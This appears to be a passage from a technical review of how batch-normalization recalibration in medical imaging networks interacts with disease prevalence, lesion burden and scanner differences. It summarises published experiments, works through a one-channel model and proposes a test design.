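Tissue around the liver can limit the suppression when every liver in the batch is fatty. If the liver fills 60% of each frame and the surroundings resemble healthy liver in this channel, the average normalized activation of fatty liver falls only from 0.92 at the training prevalence to 0.76 in an all-fatty batch. The surroundings don't prevent errors in an all-healthy batch, where the average for healthy liver rises from −0.94 to zero and half of its positions cross the threshold.

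Losing diseased pixels matters most when doctors use the segmentation to measure severity. Shimovolos, Shushko and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation to CT Reconstruction Kernels by Enforcing Cross-domain Feature Maps Consistency*, note that an outline of COVID-19 damage on a CT scan also gives an estimate of the disease's severity. If a hospital recalibrated on a batch of its sickest patients, the model predicts that the hospital would underestimate severity in those patients.

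### Rare findings and small batches

How strongly a rare finding is suppressed depends on how much of the batch it occupies. In the next table, one patient in the batch has a lesion, the rest are healthy, and D is again 5.

| Share of the patient's image | Height in a batch of 64 | Height in a batch of 8 | Height alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

A small tumour barely changes the statistics, even in a batch of eight, where its patient supplies an eighth of all positions. The risk that it will be suppressed comes from the other patients' images. A large, rare finding can also suppress itself by shifting the statistics, and this effect is stronger in smaller batches.

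Small batches are common in this field. Joshi, Osuala and colleagues (2025), in *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training*, point out that large batches of three-dimensional scans need a lot of memory, and that hospitals often need a result for one patient at a time. Waiting for a larger batch may not help, because a hospital with several scanners could mix their images in the same batch.

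Small batches also add noise to the statistics that is unrelated to disease. *TTN* (2023) reports that recalibrating a natural-image segmentation network trained on batches of eight became less accurate when the test batches were smaller than eight. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) demonstrates the effect of sample size using two samples from the source data, so there was no scanner effect to correct. It concludes that recomputed statistics need large batches with balanced classes. A screening programme can supply large batches, but not ones with balanced classes.

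### Changing part of every image

Burns and Steinhardt tested recalibration on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs, after adding a black border that left only the central 25% of each picture visible and unchanged. Replacing the source statistics with recalibrated ones cut accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet.

The border alone caused most of the loss of accuracy, which had been 94.8% and 63.8% on the untouched pictures. Recalibration caused the further loss, even though the mix of classes had not changed. Burns and Steinhardt also compared channel values at two depths in the network. The values in the centre of the picture were closer to normal before recalibration, which rescaled them to compensate for the border.

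Their simplified version has two positions. The first averages 2 for one class and 6 for the other, with a threshold at 4, and the second averages 4 for both classes. If the second position goes black, its value becomes zero and the overall mean falls from 4 to 2. Recalibration raises the mean back to 4, which also raises the lower class's average at the first position from 2 to 4. Half of that class is now on the wrong side of the threshold, although the blackout did not affect the first position, the only informative one.

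By analogy, extensive disease in one part of an image, or in another patient's image, could shift the values of a small lesion elsewhere. But the experiment is not medical evidence. The border covered 75% of every picture, more than most lesions do, and hid part of the object the network had to recognize.

Medical images have black borders too. *SmaRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pads brain scans to a cube before segmenting them, a common way to give all scans the same shape. If a new hospital's scans need more padding than the training scans, the statistics change even when the scanner settings and the patients' disease stay the same.

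### What segmentation experiments have found

The choice of statistics can change a segmentation more than the choice of adaptation method. Dong, Konz and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt*, trained networks to outline the grey matter of the spinal cord on MRI, the lungs on chest X-rays and the blood vessels of the retina. They trained each network at one site and tested it at the others, using the statistics from the training site, those of the single test image, or a mixture of the two. When the statistics were held fixed, switching adaptation methods usually changed the Dice score by less than one point out of 100.

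Switching the statistics had much larger effects, raising some scores and lowering others. For the lung network trained on the JSRT collection, moving from source statistics to those of the test image raised the score from 77.5 to 89.8. For the spinal cord network trained at the fourth site, the same change lowered the score from 75.3 to 63.2. The average over all networks rose from 64.0 to 68.8. Mixtures of the two sets of statistics did better still, but no single mixture was best everywhere. In one spinal cord example, the network missed part of the grey matter with source statistics and labeled tissue outside it with test-image statistics.

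These structures are present in every patient and vary much less in size than tumours do. The results therefore show how sensitive a segmentation network is to its statistics, but they don't test the effect of lesion burden.

Joshi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on lesions. They trained a network to outline breast tumours on MRI scans from Duke University, then tested it on 30 patients from each of two other collections, TCGA-BRCA and ISPY1. Replacing the batch-normalization statistics from training with those of the scan being segmented lowered the average Dice score from 0.625 to 0.519 on TCGA-BRCA and from 0.659 to 0.628 on ISPY1. The drop on ISPY1 is small compared with the variation between patients, whose scores had a standard deviation of more than 0.2. Their proposed adaptation method, which keeps the training statistics, scored 0.681 on TCGA-BRCA, but 0.381 when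 it used the scan's own statistics instead.

They attribute the losses to a single scan being too little to represent a new site. Lesion suppression may also have contributed, but its effect can't be distinguished from that of ordinary differences in anatomy using the scores. On TCGA-BRCA, the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the predicted and true outlines are at their worst point, rose from 16.7 to 35.2. This suggests that suppression wasn't the main cause, because it would mostly shrink or erase tumours. A large increase in this distance more often means that the network labelled tissue far from the tumour, which would fit a fall in the threshold for labelling tissue as tumour.

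Evidence from brain tumours is more favourable to recalibration. In *Adapting Off-the-Shelf Source Segmenter for Target Medical Image Segmentation*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2021) trained a network on high-grade gliomas and adapted it to low-grade ones, which differ in size and position. Their method gradually replaces the source statistics with target statistics and also trains the network to make confident predictions. The Dice score for the whole tumour rose from 79.3 to 83.6 out of 100. The researchers describe the method as robust to a change in the share of diseased pixels.

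Most of that gain seems to come from the recomputed statistics. Liu and colleagues also tested a version without the confidence training, which scored 82.5. Its only remaining training objective keeps each channel's learned scale and offset close to their source values, where they already start, so this version should do little more than recalibrate the statistics. It did well even though the tumours had changed, which is evidence that not every change in burden does harm.

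The one-channel model offers a possible explanation. Low-grade tumours often take up less contrast agent, so D may be smaller for them. If D falls from 5 to 3 while f stays at 5%, the lesion's height is 1.9 with source statistics but 2.4 after recalibration, because the fainter lesions add less to the variance. Recalibration would then recover some of the lost contrast.

Wang and colleagues adapted a brain tumour network to patients in sub-Saharan Africa and to children. The methods they compared included Tent, which recomputes the statistics and also trains each channel's scale and offset. In the table, the enhancing tumour is part of the core, which is part of the whole tumour.

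| Region | Africa, no adaptation | Africa, Tent | Children, no adaptation | Children, Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.523 | 0.615 | 0.423 | 0.409 |
| Tumour core | 0.515 | 0.601 | 0.232 | 0.261 |
| Whole tumour | 0.747 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 0.578 |

In the African patients, segmentation improved most for the inner tumour regions and worsened slightly for the whole tumour. If lesion suppression had dominated, we would expect the smaller regions to lose more accuracy than the whole tumour. But Wang and colleagues report both that many of the African scans came from low-field machines and that patients there tend to arrive at a late stage of disease. Correcting for the scanner may have outweighed any effect of the larger tumours. In the children, by contrast, segmentation of the enhancing tumour worsened slightly.

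The benchmark by Yu and colleagues covers 20 adaptation methods and seven types of imaging, with conditions including brain tumours, thyroid nodules and melanoma. On average, each family of methods did better than no adaptation, but some individual methods worsened results on particular tasks. For liver CT, the source and target data differ in lesion burden, equipment and the timing of the contrast agent, so the scores reflect the combined effect of these differences.

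In a COVID-19 study, Shimovolos and colleagues compared ways of adapting a network to CT images reconstructed with sharper settings. They did not test batch-normalization recalibration, but their results are relevant because the methods differed in how much they depended on whether the unlabelled scans contained COVID-19 lesions. Their proposed method was less sensitive to this. It compares two versions of the same scan, so both contain the same disease.

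Networks trained with instance normalization, which computes a separate mean and variance for every image, seem to cope better than the ceiling might suggest. *Full-resolution Lung Nodule Segmentation from Chest X-ray Images using Residual Encoder-Decoder Networks* (2023) reports better outlines of lung nodules with it than with batch normalization. In multiple sclerosis, *Towards an accurate and generalizable multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation model* (2023) presents example scans from new scanners on which a batch-normalized network added false lesions or missed parts of real ones, while the instance-normalized version did not. The ceiling applies to instance-normalized networks too, but lesion burden varies across their training images, so they can learn weights that allow for its effect on the statistics. A network that switches to new statistics only after training has not been able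 to adapt its weights to them.

None of these studies reports the effect of recalibration by lesion volume, so the predicted loss of small lesions remains untested. The closest results come from related methods. *Scale-aware Test-time Click Adaptation for Pulmonary Nodule and Mass Segmentation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adjusts normalization-layer parameters using a click on each lung lesion and groups the lesions by diameter. Dice scores rose by less than one point for nodules up to 10 mm and by more for masses over 30 mm, but the click gives the network information that recalibration does not. *Effect of Intensity Standardization on Deep Learning for WML Segmentation* (2023) groups brain scans by total volume of white matter lesions. Standardizing the brightness of the input images helped on scans from new sites, and networks trained without it did especially badly in patients with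 a high lesion load.

A direct test would keep a set of small lesions fixed, vary only how much disease the other patients in the batch have, and count how many of the small lesions the network still finds.

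## What experiments that vary the share of disease have found

The liver ultrasound experiments of Vianna and colleagues provide the most direct medical evidence on prevalence. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, to tell fatty livers from healthy ones on the training-site images described earlier, 84% of which show fatty liver. They tested it on images from both sites. Every patient had a liver biopsy, so the labels don't depend on anyone's reading of the ultrasound.

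The experiments varied the mix of healthy and fatty livers in a batch and compared how accurate the network was using source statistics versus recalibrated ones.

### One hospital, different mixes

When the test images come from the training hospital, there is no scanner effect to correct, so any change in accuracy after recalibration must come from the class mix or from chance. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that the one-channel model predicts.

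| Images in the batch | Source statistics | Recalibrated | Recalibrated, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% fatty, as in training | 82.3% | 83.1% | no change |
| 50% fatty | 71.9% | 67.2% | 63.2% |
| All fatty | 92.2% | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| All healthy | 51.6% | 21.9% | 14.8% |

Accuracy equals sensitivity in a batch of only diseased patients and specificity in a batch of only healthy ones. Recalibration lowered sensitivity from 92% to 84% when every liver was fatty, and raised the false-positive rate from 48% to 78% when every liver was healthy. The recalibrated network therefore called livers fatty almost as often in the healthy batch as in the fatty one, having lost most of its ability to tell the two apart.

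The predictions use none of the recalibrated results. Sensitivity and specificity with source statistics determine the model's two unknowns. The groups are 1.46 healthy standard deviations apart, and the threshold is almost exactly at the healthy mean. The formula for the effective threshold combines these values with the source prevalence of 84% to produce the predictions. They have the right direction for all three altered mixes and are off by at most 7 points, which is surprisingly good for a model that represents a whole network with a single channel.

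Accuracy falls much less with the balanced batch than with the all-healthy one because higher sensitivity partly offsets lower specificity. The balanced batch has fewer fatty livers than the training data, so the threshold falls. In the model, this raises sensitivity from 92% to 98% and lowers specificity from 52% to 29%, and accuracy falls by only 9 points.

Accuracy at the original mix is even less informative, because a program that labeled every liver fatty would score 84%, more than the network scores with either set of statistics.

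Vianna and colleagues give no error bars or number of test images for this experiment. All six accuracies at the altered mixes match whole numbers of images out of 64, so each batch probably held 64 images. If so, the number of correct answers fell by three on the balanced batch and by five on the all-fatty batch, and either drop could be due to chance. On the all-healthy batch it fell from 33 to 14, which is much harder to attribute to chance, though several images may have come from the same patient.

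### A second hospital

The 550 images from the second institution came from 55 patients with obesity, which affects how ultrasound travels through the body. The machine that produced them was not one of the training site's devices, so in this case recalibration had a difference between devices to correct.

| Images in the batch | Source statistics | Recalibrated | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
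| 69% fatty, the natural mix | 76.5% | 82.1% | +5.6 ± 4.2 |
| 50% fatty | 65.8% | 72.2% | +6.4 ± 4.9 |
| All healthy | 34.6% | 22.7% | −11.9 ± 7.7 |
| All fatty | 96.6% | 72.6% | −24.0 ± 3.7 |

A hospital that tested recalibration only on its natural mix of patients would reasonably have adopted it, but the same network failed on batches containing only one kind of liver. Its 82.1% accuracy on the natural mix means that it classified at least 42% of the healthy livers correctly, even if it got every fatty one right. In the all-healthy batch it classified only 23% correctly, although the livers and the machine were the same and only the other images in the batch had changed.

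With source statistics, the network called 97% of fatty livers and 65% of healthy ones fatty, compared with 92% and 48% at the training hospital. In the one-channel model, an offset of about 0.4 standard deviations of the healthy group explains both increases, and this is a rough estimate of the site difference. It is unclear whether the offset came from the machine or from the patients' obesity.

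The break-even rule requires an offset of about 0.2 at the natural mix, 0.5 at the balanced mix and 1.2 in the all-healthy batch. The rule is only approximate here, because the threshold is not at the source mean. It correctly predicts a gain at the natural mix and a loss in the all-healthy batch. For the balanced batch it predicts roughly a tie, but the measured gain was 6.4 points. This may be because the new machine changed some channels more than others, so resetting each one improved the separation between the groups as well as the threshold.

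In the all-fatty batch, the offset had raised sensitivity to 97% by making the network call nearly everything fatty. Recalibration removed that advantage and also raised the threshold because of the disease in the batch. The model predicts a sensitivity of 85%, but the measured value was 73%, so the model accounts for only part of the drop.

The healthy group is also small. If each patient contributed ten images, the all-healthy batch came from about 17 people.

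### Adding noise

Vianna and colleagues also added artificial speckle, the grainy texture typical of ultrasound, to the second hospital's images at four strengths. The all-healthy batch, which had lost 11.9 points without added speckle, gained 3.4 points at the weakest strength and 9.9 at the strongest. The share of livers called fatty, calculated from their reported accuracies, shows where the gain came from.

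| Added noise | Healthy batch, source | Healthy batch, recalibrated | Fatty batch, source | Fatty batch, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 77% | 97% | 73% |
| Level 1 | 77% | 74% | 99% | 74% |
| Level 2 | 78% | 74% | 95% | 72% |
| Level 3 | 76% | 73% | 86% | 73% |
| Level 4 | 84% | 74% | 80% | 74% |

The recalibrated network classified about three quarters of the livers as fatty in every row, whether all or none of them were. Noise barely affected it, but made the source-statistics network worse, until that network misclassified more healthy livers as fatty than the recalibrated one did.

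The break-even rule predicts such a crossover when the scanner effect grows and the class mix stays fixed. For healthy livers, the crossover came at or below the weakest noise level, although the gains at the first three levels (2.8 to 4.1 points) are no larger than their spreads. For fatty livers, there was no crossover. The loss shrank from 24.0 points to 5.8, but the source-statistics network still scored better because it classified so many livers as fatty and every liver in the batch was fatty.

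A gain in accuracy on the all-healthy batch doesn't mean that the network could diagnose again. At the strongest noise, it couldn't distinguish the all-healthy batch from the all-fatty one with either the original or the recalibrated statistics. Recalibration was more useful in mixed batches. At the same noise level, it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 59.9% when half the images were healthy and half were fatty.

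Recalibration beat the source statistics in 14 of the 20 combinations of mix and noise. This count weights all combinations equally, but a clinic whose batches are nearly all healthy would encounter the unfavourable ones far more often. Further training on the unlabelled batch with Tent did not help with the extreme mixes. Without added noise, it lost the same 11.9 and 24.0 points as plain recalibration.

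### A controlled comparison with photographs

CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, allows a cleaner version of the experiment. Vianna and colleagues trained a ResNet-26 on equal numbers of clean images from each class. They recalibrated it on batches of 500 corrupted images drawn from ten, five, three or one of the classes, using 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The table gives the change in accuracy from recalibration, in percentage points.

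| Classes in the batch | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | −1.6 | +2.2 | +6.3 | +10.8 | +16.4 | +25.2 |
| Five | −15.2 | −13.0 | −9.6 | −4.9 | +0.1 | +9.0 |
| Three | −32.4 | −28.1 | −24.2 | −19.4 | −13.4 | −3.5 |
| One | −75.1 | −70.2 | −65.5 | −60.5 | −53.7 | −42.2 |

The more the batch's class mix differs from the training mix, the stronger the corruption must be before recalibration helps. With all ten classes, recalibration helps even at the weakest corruption level. With five classes, it starts to help at level 4, and with three, it doesn't help at any level tested.

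The underlying accuracies follow the same pattern as the ultrasound results. With source statistics, accuracy depends almost entirely on corruption, and at level 5 it is between 53% and 59% for every class mix. In one-class batches, recalibrated accuracy depends almost entirely on the mix, and falls only from 20% on clean images to 17% at level 5. Across the 19 kinds of corruption at that level, recalibrated accuracy on one-class batches is between 13% and 19%, while accuracy with source statistics never averages below 33%.

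These one-class batches are an extreme case because they raise one class from 10% of the images to 100%. Vianna and colleagues also drew batches with random, uneven class shares. When the shares were moderately uneven, recalibration lost 10.0 points on clean images and began to help at level 3.

When they recalibrated the network on a batch from a single class, it did very badly on that class. Classes missing from the batch lost less accuracy, and some improved slightly. A hospital's equivalent would be a network that misreads images from the most common kind of patient in the batch but still does well on a balanced test set.

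Results on other collections are less uniform, and a more uneven mix of classes evidently doesn't make recalibration worse on every dataset. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* tests recalibration on PACS, a set of objects shown in four styles such as photographs and sketches. With balanced classes and batches of 128, recalibration raised accuracy from 83.1% to 84.3%. When the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, it lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 66.6%. On VisDA, where a network trained on synthetic images has to recognize real ones, recalibration lowered the score by 2.8 points with balanced classes but raised it by 0.6 points at the same 100-to-1 imbalance. The VisDA scores are average precision, not accuracy, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

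Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, looked for the same relationship in plant disease. Paul trained three networks on each of three image collections and tested them on the other two, giving 18 results. Recalibration lowered the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.119 for ResNet50 and by 0.060 for EfficientNet-B0, and raised it by 0.013 for MobileNetV2. The harm tended to be greater where the two collections' class mixes differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Paul reports a p-value of 0.009, but that overstates the evidence, because the 18 results come from six source–target pairs and one training run each. The collections also differ in background and lighting, and this comparison can't separate their effects from those of class mix.

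### Why common benchmarks hide the problem

Some of the best medical results for recalibration come from Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals used to test recognition of metastatic breast cancer. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* reports that recalibration raised accuracy on an unseen hospital from 70.3% to 89.9%. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so this gain is good evidence that recalibration corrects a real scanner effect.

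WILDS-Camelyon, the usual version of the Camelyon dataset, consists of small patches that its makers sampled so that about half contain tumour, so results on it are not evidence about prevalence. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) lists tumour shares of 50.2% at one target hospital and 50.4% at another. Under the break-even rule, recalibration does no harm when source and target have equal prevalence, so almost any scanner effect is enough to justify it. A hospital's own slides would give a much lower tumour share, because tumour fills much less than half of the tissue on most lymph-node slides.

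The choice of score can also hide the problem. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, classified 5,036 stomach-tissue slides from five Korean hospitals. They subtracted each hospital's mean from features extracted by a frozen network. This resembles recalibrating a batch-normalization mean, except that they also did it during training. The share of malignant slides ranged from 29% to 49% across the hospitals, but they did not vary it deliberately.

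They concluded that ten unlabelled slides are enough to set up a new hospital, because using all its slides instead of ten changed the average AUC by less than 0.001. But if 30% of a hospital's slides are malignant, a random ten will include at most one malignant slide 15% of the time and at least five another 15% of the time. The AUC within a hospital would largely not reflect the resulting shifts in threshold.

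Their other results depend on which score is used. For one classifier, subtracting the means barely changed the AUC (from 0.839 to 0.837) but lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 73.4%. For another, the average of the five hospitals' AUCs rose by 0.009, but the AUC over all slides pooled fell by 0.008. The one-channel model predicts a fall in pooled AUC when groups with different prevalence each have their own mean subtracted. There are other possible explanations, since Vanchhay and colleagues note that one hospital supplies half the slides and that scores may not be comparable between sites.

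### How narrow the evidence is

A search of preprint and medical databases found no medical study from 2025 or 2026 that varies the share of disease while recalibrating batch normalization, though some recent work comes close. Nielen and colleagues adapt networks on four medical datasets but vary the class mix only on photographs, and their networks for two-dimensional images don't use batch normalization. Yu and colleagues find that several methods get much worse when hospitals or devices differ greatly, but they organize their comparison around imaging type and changes in appearance. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), which combines models from several hospitals, notes that prevalence differs between hospitals and between batches but leaves extreme imbalance to possible extensions.

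The direct medical evidence therefore covers one disease, one type of imaging, one network design and two hospitals. Fatty liver is diffuse, so these experiments provide little evidence about small tumours. Vianna and colleagues also did not test any prevalence between 0% and 50%, the range that includes prevalences in cancer screening and many ordinary clinics.

### A test that would expose the problem

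Vianna and colleagues scored the ultrasound network on the same images they used to recalibrate the statistics, so an all-healthy batch could reveal false positives but not missed disease. A more informative test would compute the statistics on one set of images, freeze them, and then score the network on a separate, fixed set of healthy and diseased patients. Sensitivity and specificity could then be measured for every mix of healthy and diseased images in the first set, and any change in them would have to come from the statistics.

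To separate the effects of hospital, disease prevalence and the extent of disease in each diseased image, an experiment should vary all three independently in the images used to compute the statistics and compare the results across combinations.

| Images that supply the statistics | From the training hospital | From a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Same prevalence and extent as in training | Sampling noise only | Site effect |
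| Different prevalence, same extent | Effect of prevalence | Site effect and prevalence |
| Same prevalence, different extent | Effect of lesion size | Site effect and lesion size |

The prevalences tested should include 0%, the training value and at least one realistic low value, such as 0.6% for breast screening. Each combination of conditions needs many random draws of images, because a single batch may be unusual. No patient should appear in both the recalibration set and the test set. The model with its source statistics needs only one run on each hospital's test set.

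Lesion burden is prevalence multiplied by the average share of each diseased image that lesions cover. A batch with 10% prevalence and lesions covering 20% of each diseased image therefore has the same burden as one with 20% prevalence and lesions covering 10%. In the simple segmentation model, both batches give the same statistics. If a real network did clearly better with one than with the other, lesion burden alone would not be enough to predict the harm.

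The results should include sensitivity and specificity at a threshold chosen before recalibration. For segmentation, they should also include the share of lesions found in each size group. Overall accuracy can hide changes because a drop in sensitivity can be offset by a rise in specificity. The test set must also include enough diseased patients. If true sensitivity is 90%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 7 points with 64 diseased patients and less than 3 with 500.

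A new hospital usually has different patients as well as a different scanner, as with the obese patients in the liver study. Scanning the same people on both machines would isolate the scanner effect, but few hospitals have such data. The part of the test that uses only the training hospital's data is much easier to run. For fatty liver, the biopsy reports already grade how much fat each liver contains, so researchers could vary severity as well as prevalence without collecting new images.

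## Why unlabelled images cannot separate scanner from disease

Vianna and colleagues could vary the class mix and the noise separately because they had labels. A hospital with a new scanner usually has only unlabelled images, in which the effects of the scanner and the patients are combined. Very different combinations of these effects can produce identical batch-normalization statistics, even though the model should be recalibrated for some combinations and left alone for others.

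### Two numbers, three unknowns

In the one-channel model, the developers can measure m, s and D on labelled source images. At the new hospital they don't know the scanner's scale a, its offset b or the prevalence p. The channel gives them only two numbers, the mean and variance of the raw target values:

$$\hat\mu=a(m+pD)+b,\qquad \hat\sigma^2=a^2\left(s^2+p(1-p)D^2\right).$$

For any assumed prevalence, the variance equation gives a scale and the mean equation then gives an offset, so every prevalence from 0% to 100% fits the data perfectly.

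Suppose again that healthy patients follow N(0, 1), diseased patients follow N(3, 1), source prevalence is 50% and the threshold is 1.5. The new hospital's images have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 1.81. Each row of the table describes a case that would produce exactly this mean and variance. The last column gives the original threshold converted to the new scanner's scale.

| Assumed prevalence | Scanner scale | Scanner offset | Converted threshold |
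|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.35 | 0.30 | 2.32 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.79 | −0.41 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.746 | −0.819 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 1 | −2.40 | −0.90 |

One hospital with these statistics could have the same scanner as the source and a prevalence of 10%. Another could have the source's prevalence of 50% and a scanner that multiplies every value by 0.746 and subtracts 0.819. The low-prevalence hospital should keep the source statistics, and the new-scanner hospital should recalibrate.

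| Hospital | Source statistics | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low prevalence, same scanner | 93% sensitivity, 93% specificity | 99.7% sensitivity, 62% specificity |
| Same prevalence, new scanner | 46% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 93% sensitivity, 93% specificity |

Any automatic rule that uses only the mean and variance must treat the two hospitals alike. Averaging the source and target statistics as a compromise puts the threshold at 0.9. The model then wrongly flags 18% of healthy patients at the low-prevalence hospital and misses 24% of diseased patients at the hospital with the new scanner.

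A larger batch would estimate the mean of 0.3 and the variance of 1.81 more precisely, but it couldn't tell the two hospitals apart, because both have exactly those values. More channels don't help either if the scanner can affect each one differently. A layer with 500 channels provides 500 means and 500 variances, but the scanner has an unknown scale and offset for each channel. With prevalence, that makes 1,001 unknowns and only 1,000 measurements.

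Comparing the accuracy of the two options would require labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that every method of estimating accuracy on unlabelled target data depends on an assumption about the type of shift, and may be useless if the shift is of a different type.

### Matching the whole distribution

The channel's histogram has a different shape at each hospital. At the low-prevalence hospital it has a large hump at 0 and a small one at 3, while at the new-scanner hospital it has two equal humps at −0.82 and 1.42. A method that aligned the whole distribution with the source, not just its mean and variance, would use this extra detail to make the hospitals look alike, which is the wrong goal when their patients differ.

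With a single channel, the alignment matches ranks, so the median target value becomes the median source value, and so on. Half of the source values lie above the threshold, so half of the target values must land above it too. At the low-prevalence hospital only 10% of patients are ill, so at least 40 of every 90 healthy patients (44%) become false positives, compared with 38% under ordinary recalibration. The closer match therefore does more harm. Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, the score mapping for mammograms described earlier, matches a model's outputs in this way and therefore needs similar prevalence at both sites.

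An analyst could use the two humps to work out which explanation is right, but only by assuming that the scanner just scales and shifts the values. If the scanner can apply any increasing curve, then for every prevalence strictly between 0% and 100%, some curve turns the source groups, mixed at that prevalence, into exactly the observed histogram. The histogram then contains no information about prevalence.

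Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* that distribution matching can change what an image shows. They used CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired examples to convert one type of image into another. One network produces the converted images, while a second is trained to distinguish them from real images of the target type. The first network does best when its output resembles the target collection in every respect, including the proportion of images that show a tumour.

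Cohen and colleagues took 1,700 slices of synthetic brain MRI from the BRATS2013 collection, half of them with tumours, and used 1,400 to build training sets and 300 for testing. The task was to convert FLAIR images into T1-weighted images, which come from a different MRI setting and show tissue with different contrast. In every training set, half of the FLAIR images showed tumours, while the share of T1 images with tumours varied from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. A separate classifier with 80% accuracy, rather than a doctor, judged whether each converted image showed a tumour.

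The classifier labelled more converted test images as tumours when more of the T1 training images had tumours. In the examples shown, a CycleGAN trained with only healthy T1 images removed tumours from patients' scans, and one trained with only tumour images added tumours to healthy brains. CycleGAN also has to convert each image back to the original, but this didn't prevent the errors, because a network can store the information needed to recover the original invisibly in the converted image.

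They repeated the experiment with two methods that train on paired FLAIR and T1 images of the same slice, for a total of 33 trained models. A conditional GAN, which still matches distributions but also uses the pairing, gave steadier diagnoses, although its pixel errors changed with the tumour share. The other method was the least affected. It doesn't match distributions and only minimizes the difference between each converted image and the true one. It failed mainly on tumour slices when its training set contained no tumours. When every training slice had a tumour, it could still convert healthy slices, probably because tumour slices also contain healthy tissue.

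Cohen and colleagues advise against using such converted images for diagnosis, though they don't object to using them as extra training data. Their experiment is evidence about the general mechanism, and the classifier that judged the images was wrong 20% of the time. Recalibration only rescales channels, so it can't add a tumour to an image. But like CycleGAN, it relies on the target collection having the right amount of disease.

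### A lower bound on the error

Many adaptation methods leave the images alone and train a network so that its internal representation has the same distribution in source and target. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that this has a cost when class proportions differ. If ε is the error rate, Y the class proportions and Z the representation, then

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \frac12\Big(d(Y_S,Y_T)-d(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2.$$

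Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound holds whenever the class proportions are at least as far apart as the representations. In that case, bringing the representations closer raises the minimum total error. If the prevalences are 50% and 10% and the representations are perfectly aligned, the two error rates must add up to at least 7 percentage points.

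The paper notes that this bound isn't necessarily the tightest, and for two classes a simple count gives a much stronger one. If the representations are perfectly aligned, the classifier flags the same share q of patients at both hospitals. Its error rate is at least |q − 50%| at the source and at least |q − 10%| at the target, so the two rates sum to at least 40 points for any q. Neither bound strictly applies to recalibration, which aligns only means and variances. Still, the error rates in the one-channel example, 7% at the source and 34% at the low-prevalence hospital, sum to 41 points.

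Using separate transformations for source and target provides no escape, because a corollary in the paper extends the bound to that case.

Equal class proportions don't guarantee success either. In the paper's counterexample, source values are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and the upper half are positive, while target values are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and the lower half are positive. Shifting both onto the range from 0 to 1 makes their distributions identical, but source positives overlap target negatives, and vice versa. Any classifier's source and target error rates then add up to 100%, although a simple rule on the unshifted values would have made no errors.

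The accompanying experiments adapted digit classifiers between three collections with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose for about ten training iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theorem, but the collections also differ in appearance.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the bound to any number of classes and proposed a way round it. The method reweights the source classes to match the target's class proportions before aligning the representations. It estimates those proportions from how often the classifier confuses each class with another on labelled source data and how often it predicts each class on the target.

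The prevalence estimate is correct if images of each class look the same in the source and target data. At the low-prevalence hospital, the source model flags 15% of patients, and correcting for its known error rates gives the true prevalence of 10%. At the new-scanner hospital, it flags 23%, and the same correction gives 19%, although the true prevalence is 50%. The method cannot detect that the scanner caused this error.

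Tachet des Combes and colleagues require each class to look the same in source and target only in the network's representation, not in the original images, so a network that learned to ignore the scanner would meet their requirement. They prove that aligning the reweighted distributions achieves this if each class occupies a separate region in both source and target. Obvious tumours might meet that condition, but faint lesions that resemble healthy tissue would not.

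### Five ways for hospitals to differ

The statistics can also change for reasons other than prevalence and equipment. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish five types of shift by what changes between the training data and the new site. The last column of the table, which is not part of their scheme, gives the quantity that each shift would change in the one-channel model.

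| Shift | What changes | Examples | One-channel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Baseline rates, balance of cases and controls | p |
| Acquisition | How anatomy becomes an image | Scanner, resolution, protocol | a and b |
| Population | The patients' anatomy | Age, sex, genetics | m and s |
| Manifestation | How the disease appears in the body | More advanced disease | D |
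| Annotation | How people label the same image | Grading rules, experience | none |

This makes the identification problem worse, because the two numbers now depend on six quantities. A third hospital could have the source's scanner and prevalence but milder disease (D = 0.6) and more variation between patients (a variance of 1.72 in each group). Its images would also have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 1.81. The model would perform poorly there with either set of statistics, because the groups overlap so much that even the best threshold misclassifies 41% of patients.

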